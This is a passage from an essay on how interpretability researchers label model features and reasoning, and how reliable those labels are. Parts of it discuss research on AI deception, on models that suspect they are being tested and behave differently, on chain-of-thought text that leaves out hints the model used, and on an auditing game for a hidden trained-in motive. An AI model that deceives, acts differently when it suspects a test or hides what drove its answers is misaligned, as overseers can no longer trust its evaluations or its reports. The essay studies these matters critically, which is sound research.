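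Mitchell noticed that AI researchers also name their tests this way. When programs beat people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", one headline said computers were getting better than humans at reading. But programs could pass some of these tests by picking up statistical shortcuts in the questions. Language models have become much more capable since 2021, but that doesn't make the names of their parts any more reliable.

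### How a feature gets its name

McDermott's programmers chose a name and then wrote the code, but the parts of a trained network exist before anyone names them. A sparse autoencoder produces features with numbers such as 13143, which are as uninformative as G0034, and someone has to find out what each feature responds to, if anything in particular.

To label a feature, a person or a language model usually reads the passages that activate it most and writes a phrase describing what they have in common. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 do this for about 300,000 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, labels a few features this way and treats the results as aids to the reader, "not as definitive names for model circuits".

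The people who run this procedure determine some of a label's content before anyone writes it. If their collection of texts contains no Basque, a feature for Basque will get some other name. If they look only at the strongest activations, they won't see what activates the feature weakly. The label also has to go beyond the examples. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) imagine a feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which anyone would call a mathematics feature. But the three words would also fit "university courses" or "technical terms", and these labels lead to different predictions about whether the feature is active on "seven" and "metabolism".

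A real case from the same paper shows how easily a reasonable label can be wrong. Feature 13143 in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, was apparently active on every word that begins with *sta*, such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", except "state", which activated another feature. The label "words that begin with *sta*" misses this exception, which an expert discovered only by reading the two features' examples side by side.

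Even the word "feature" encourages people to confuse the label with the thing it labels. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe features as interpretable properties encoded in neurons, and a few lines later as directions in a network's activation space. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that this usage confuses the vehicle, a pattern of numbers in the network, with its content, such as a curve in a picture. Someone who reports having found "the deception feature" has found a direction, and still has to show that it has anything to do with deception.

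### How well the labels do

OpenAI's team scored its labels by having GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations from the label alone and comparing them with the real activations. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 neurons from the top-scoring 0.6% on new sentences. The neurons were active for 64% of the phrases their labels covered, and the labels covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and also responded to something in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

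The original scores did not reflect these errors because they were based on only ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if one of the random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%, so the scoring will almost always fail to detect that half the label is wrong.

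Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output in the way their labels suggested. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron labelled "years" holds information about the year that the model uses to answer, copying in the neuron's activation from a prompt with another year should change the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons worked this way. They also suspected that single neurons are the wrong unit to label, and most researchers have since switched to labelling the features of sparse autoencoders.

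The scores for these newer labels also have problems. When Heap and colleagues had a language model judge whether marked words fitted a label, features of untrained networks could score about as well as those of trained ones. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that one widely used version of this test can be passed without looking at the label.

Counting the marks usually shows whether a passage activated the feature, even without the label. Suppose a feature is active on four words in a typical passage, but only two of them reach 30% of the strongest activation. The software marks those two. In passages where the feature is inactive, the software marks four words at random, because it bases that number on all the active words. On average, passages that activated a feature had 1.9 marks and the others had 3.6. A rule based on how many marks the inactive passages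 get, which ignored the label, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of passage. Language models given the labels were right 83.8% of the time.

The language models apparently weren't using the trick, since one of them did about as well when Chen made the numbers of marks equal. The labels may well have helped them, but the score can't show this. Chen's test on ordinary text without such clues was more informative. A scoring model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right label, and 0.013 when it had another feature's label. These labels therefore contain some information about their features, though not a great deal. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features are wrong.

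Kim and colleagues asked three interpretability researchers to check the labels of features in their autoencoder. Each researcher judged about a hundred by hand, and software extended those judgements to the rest of the 16,384 features. Depending on the researcher, 45% to 51% of the features counted as well explained, and most of the others seemed to respond to no coherent pattern. These percentages are rough, because the software's judgements agreed poorly with a more careful set that one author made later. More worryingly, a rule based on automatic scores alone accepted 58% of the incoherent features in that careful set as well explained.

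AI agents make a similar mistake. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), agents searched for features that respond to a given concept, such as text in Portuguese, and tested candidates on sentences they wrote themselves. Features that did well on these sentences often did badly on ones the agents hadn't seen. An agent that has decided what a feature means is likely to write sentences that fit that meaning, much as the chemists found a role for phlogiston in whatever they observed.

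*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, distinguishes three claims people might make when they label a feature. If they call it "positive sentiment", the claim could be that the feature predicts whether a review is positive, that adding to the feature makes the model write more positively, or that the model itself relies on the feature when it judges reviews. Each claim needs its own test.

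### Descriptions in whole sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic replaced short labels with paragraphs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into an English description, and another copy to turn the description back into an activation. A description scores higher the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. After training, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

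Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". McDermott would surely have asked what the method does, described in duller terms. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, answer that it finds words from which another network can recover a list of numbers. They imagine a two-part description of a state. One part lists apologetic words that activate it, such as "sorry", and the other claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The second network may need only the apologetic words. If so, we could delete the claim about bad news, or replace it with a false one about guessing the reader's social class, and the network might recover the numbers almost as well.

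Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested something close to this by deleting single claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims about the text lowered the score more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the score is somewhat related to truth. But the trend was noisy, and deleting false claims on roughly the right subject lowered the score more than deleting unrelated ones. One such false claim, in a description of a text about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but has no such text to check when a description claims that the model is softening bad news. The deletion test didn't cover claims of that kind.

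Šekrst and Geld are right that a good reconstruction can't establish what a state does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely accept this. They advise readers to look for recurring themes, and they checked their own main findings by other methods.

### "The model represents space"

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark put a claim of this kind in the title of *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave the names of thousands of places to Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta, and fitted linear probes that predicted each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. The predicted positions formed a recognisable map of the world. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual units whose activity varied with the coordinates.

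Gurnee and Tegmark supplied the latitude and longitude coordinates, and one of their tests shows that this mattered. When they left a country out of the data used to fit the probe, the probe tended to put that country's cities in roughly the right direction from other places but in the wrong position. They cautiously concluded that the model had learned something about how places are arranged, and that the probe had memorised how to convert this into human coordinates.

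The result is less surprising when compared with a null model based on word statistics. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed that they could estimate the relative locations of cities from statistics of how the cities' names occur in newspapers alone. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later did the same for Middle-earth with the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Places that are close together tend to be mentioned in the same passages, so a model that learns which words go together will learn some geography, whether or not it uses that knowledge.

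Yida Chen and colleagues tested whether models use information about location by changing the directions that carried it in two other language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. They reported in 2023 that this affected the models' next-word predictions and their performance on a task that required geography. This is evidence that those two models use the information, which makes it more likely that Llama 2 does too.

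So it is fair to say that Llama 2's activations for a place name carry information about where the place is, in a form that later layers could easily use. "Represents space" suggests something more like a map, which would let the model work out distances and directions. A researcher could test for that by replacing the location part of Madrid's activations with Tokyo's. If the model has a map, its answers about which cities are near Madrid, how long a flight there takes and what time it is there should all change together, but it should still say that people in Madrid speak Spanish. The claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps track of its position in a line of text has much better support, because Gurnee and other colleagues found the steps that use the position and showed that altering the tracked position changed the line breaks.

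### "This is a deception feature"

Suppose a feature's strongest examples come from stories about swindlers, and someone labels it "deception". The examples are evidence that the feature is often active when a text is about deceit, but a safety team wants to know whether the model is deceiving the person it is talking to. The feature should be active when the model honestly summarises a fraud trial, and it might not be active when the model lies about whether it has tested some code. When Anthropic researchers published features with labels like this in 2024, they warned that knowing about lies is different from telling them.

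Williams and colleagues show how much we assume when we use the word "deception". On the standard philosophical view, deceiving people means intentionally causing them to believe something false, and lying means asserting something you don't believe. A model can therefore write false sentences in a story, in a role it was asked to play, or by mistake, without deceiving anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether language models have intentions and beliefs. We could avoid this dispute with a looser definition, such as producing output that predictably misleads people, but then we could identify deception from the output and its effects, without looking inside the model.

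Research on lie detection has already run into these problems. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true, and called their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such probes could fail on simple variations, such as statements containing "not". They also argued that a state that correlates with the truth isn't a belief unless the model uses it. In response, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built more varied sets of statements and tested whether intervening on the directions they found changed the model's answers. Their evidence concerns whether a model treats a statement as true, which isn't enough to show that a model is lying.

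A label made from a feature's strongest examples is particularly weak evidence when the feature is inactive. If the label is "deception", for example, those examples leave out any deception that failed to activate the feature. If the feature did only as well as the neurons that Huang and colleagues tested, it would miss 36% of the cases its label covers, and half of what activated it would be something other than deception. A false alarm wastes the time someone takes to read a transcript, but a safety team that treats inactivity as proof of honesty might release a dangerous model.

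Even with a reliable detector, developers would still have to decide what to do about the circuits it found. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that conceal information. One hides a model's ability to write malware from regulators. Another withholds public figures' home addresses. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and directs them to emergency care. Removing every circuit labeled "concealment" would make the model worse in the last two cases.

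"Evaluation awareness", a model's suspicion that it is being tested, is probably the closest thing to a deception label that a company has used in safety decisions. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the test is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to look for suspicions that the model didn't express. According to Anthropic, the autoencoders' descriptions indicated awareness on 26% of the problems in one popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

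Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't check the measure against what the model believed, so they tested whether it changed when it should. It generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards the idea that it was being tested, and fell when they steered it away. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark's format would react in the same way.

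Their objection is supported by the two transcripts that the measure flagged among 50 real coding sessions. In both, the user was designing an evaluation, so the descriptions had evidently picked up the topic of the conversation rather than a suspicion about it. The measure still has some use, because something in the model clearly distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and that alone is a reason for caution about test results. But the measure isn't yet good evidence of what the model believes. The label "deception feature" is harder to justify. Unless researchers have tested the feature on new lies and on honest talk about lying, the label should mean only that the feature responds to texts about deception.

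### "The model is reasoning"

Many language models write out a long series of steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Companies and users call this text "reasoning" or "thinking". In 2025 the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that these names are harmful because they lead people to trust the text as a record of how the model reached its answer. They prefer to call the steps "intermediate tokens", a neutral name like G0034.

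Part of their evidence came from small networks that some of the same researchers had trained to find routes through mazes. Before giving a route, each network wrote out the steps of a standard search method. Networks trained on steps from other mazes did about as well as those trained on the correct steps, and sometimes better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. So writing steps can help a network even when the steps make no sense as reasoning about the problem. These networks were far smaller than commercial language models and were trained differently, so the experiment shows only that this can happen.

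Researchers have tested larger models by altering their written reasoning. Suppose a model multiplies 27 by 64 and writes that 27 × 60 = 1,620 and 27 × 4 = 108. If we change 108 to 118 and the model answers 1,738 instead of 1,728, it is using what it wrote. If it still answers 1,728, it got the answer some other way or corrected the error. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2023 study in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes, and the answer often stayed the same. But Lanham and colleagues also found that the models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and barely used it for others.

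A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models some example questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question, but justified the choice with arguments about the question's subject. In 2025 Anthropic researchers put hints in questions and looked at cases where a model had used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of those cases.

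The models may still reason despite these results, since people fail similar tests. In a 2005 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly swapped the pictures. Many people didn't notice, and gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. The usual conclusion is that people's explanations aren't always a record of what happened, not that people can't reason.

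"The model is reasoning" therefore combines two claims that need different evidence. One is that working in steps lets the model solve problems it couldn't solve at once. Researchers can test this by removing the steps, and models do answer more questions correctly when they write their steps out. The other is that the text the model wrote shows why it gave a particular answer. To test that, researchers have to change the text and see whether the answer changes. A safety team that reads chains of thought can learn much more from a model that writes down a plan to cheat than from one that mentions no such plan.

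### What labels are good for

An unconfirmed label can still be useful because it suggests where to look. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In these cases, the natural language autoencoder repeatedly described the user as probably not a native English speaker. This led Anthropic's researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers still in the original language. Even if the descriptions had been wrong about what the model "suspected", they would have been useful, because the researchers could check the faulty data directly.

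Some labels have also passed the kind of test that the neuron labels studied by Huang and colleagues failed. Šekrst and Geld recount how Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and activated one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Knowing which texts activate the "Texas" feature would not have been enough to be sure of this result, so it supports the label as a claim about what the feature does.

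Longer descriptions have had some success too. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end the second with "rabbit", according to the description of its activity at the line break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, along with the words that went with it, and turned both versions back into activations. When they steered the model by the difference between the two, it switched to rhymes such as "mouse" and "house" about half the time. That is not very reliable, and some results were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". But the evidence comes from what the model wrote, not from the score for rebuilding its activity.

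Anthropic also ran an auditing game in which an AI agent had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Without access to the training data, agents with natural language autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The method clearly helps, but agents using it still missed the motive in most attempts.

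All these tests are much easier to do on a network than on a brain, because researchers can inspect every weight and repeat a run exactly. A mouse never runs down the same corridor twice in quite the same state. Tests of labels can be repeated too. Chen reran the original scoring software on 2,030 stored tests and recovered exactly which words it had marked, although nobody had saved them. Neuroscientists often can't test a word like "represents" because the necessary experiment is impossible. AI researchers can usually do such experiments on open models, but outsiders can't do them on a company's private ones.

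### Does interpretability need philosophers?

Better experiments don't settle which words to use, and Williams and colleagues argue that philosophers can help choose them. In one of their examples, introspection, early studies tested whether language models' statements about themselves were accurate. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long pointed out that a model might get these right from general knowledge about systems like itself. He then worked with AI researchers on a better test of whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first one's outputs. The second model is a null model, because it has the same information about the behaviour but no access to the first model's internal states.

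Williams and colleagues also challenge the search for a network's one true set of features. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without asking which is the correct level, and an interpretability researcher might similarly need one set of features to control a model and another to detect deception. This conflicts with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has one true explanation. It also means that anyone who reuses a label needs to check that it suits the new use. For example, a feature chosen because adding it makes a model write more positively may not detect when the model judges a review to be positive.

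The objection that AI researchers could do this philosophy themselves has some force. McDermott, a computer scientist, saw what was wrong with UNDERSTAND without outside help. Williams and colleagues reply that doing it well takes training and knowledge of a large literature, and that people who aren't busy building the systems find it easier to question the assumptions behind them. The history of lie detection supports them, since two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, found that the probes failed on sentences containing "not". But they found this by running the probes on new sentences, just as a programmer would have run G0034 to find out what it does.
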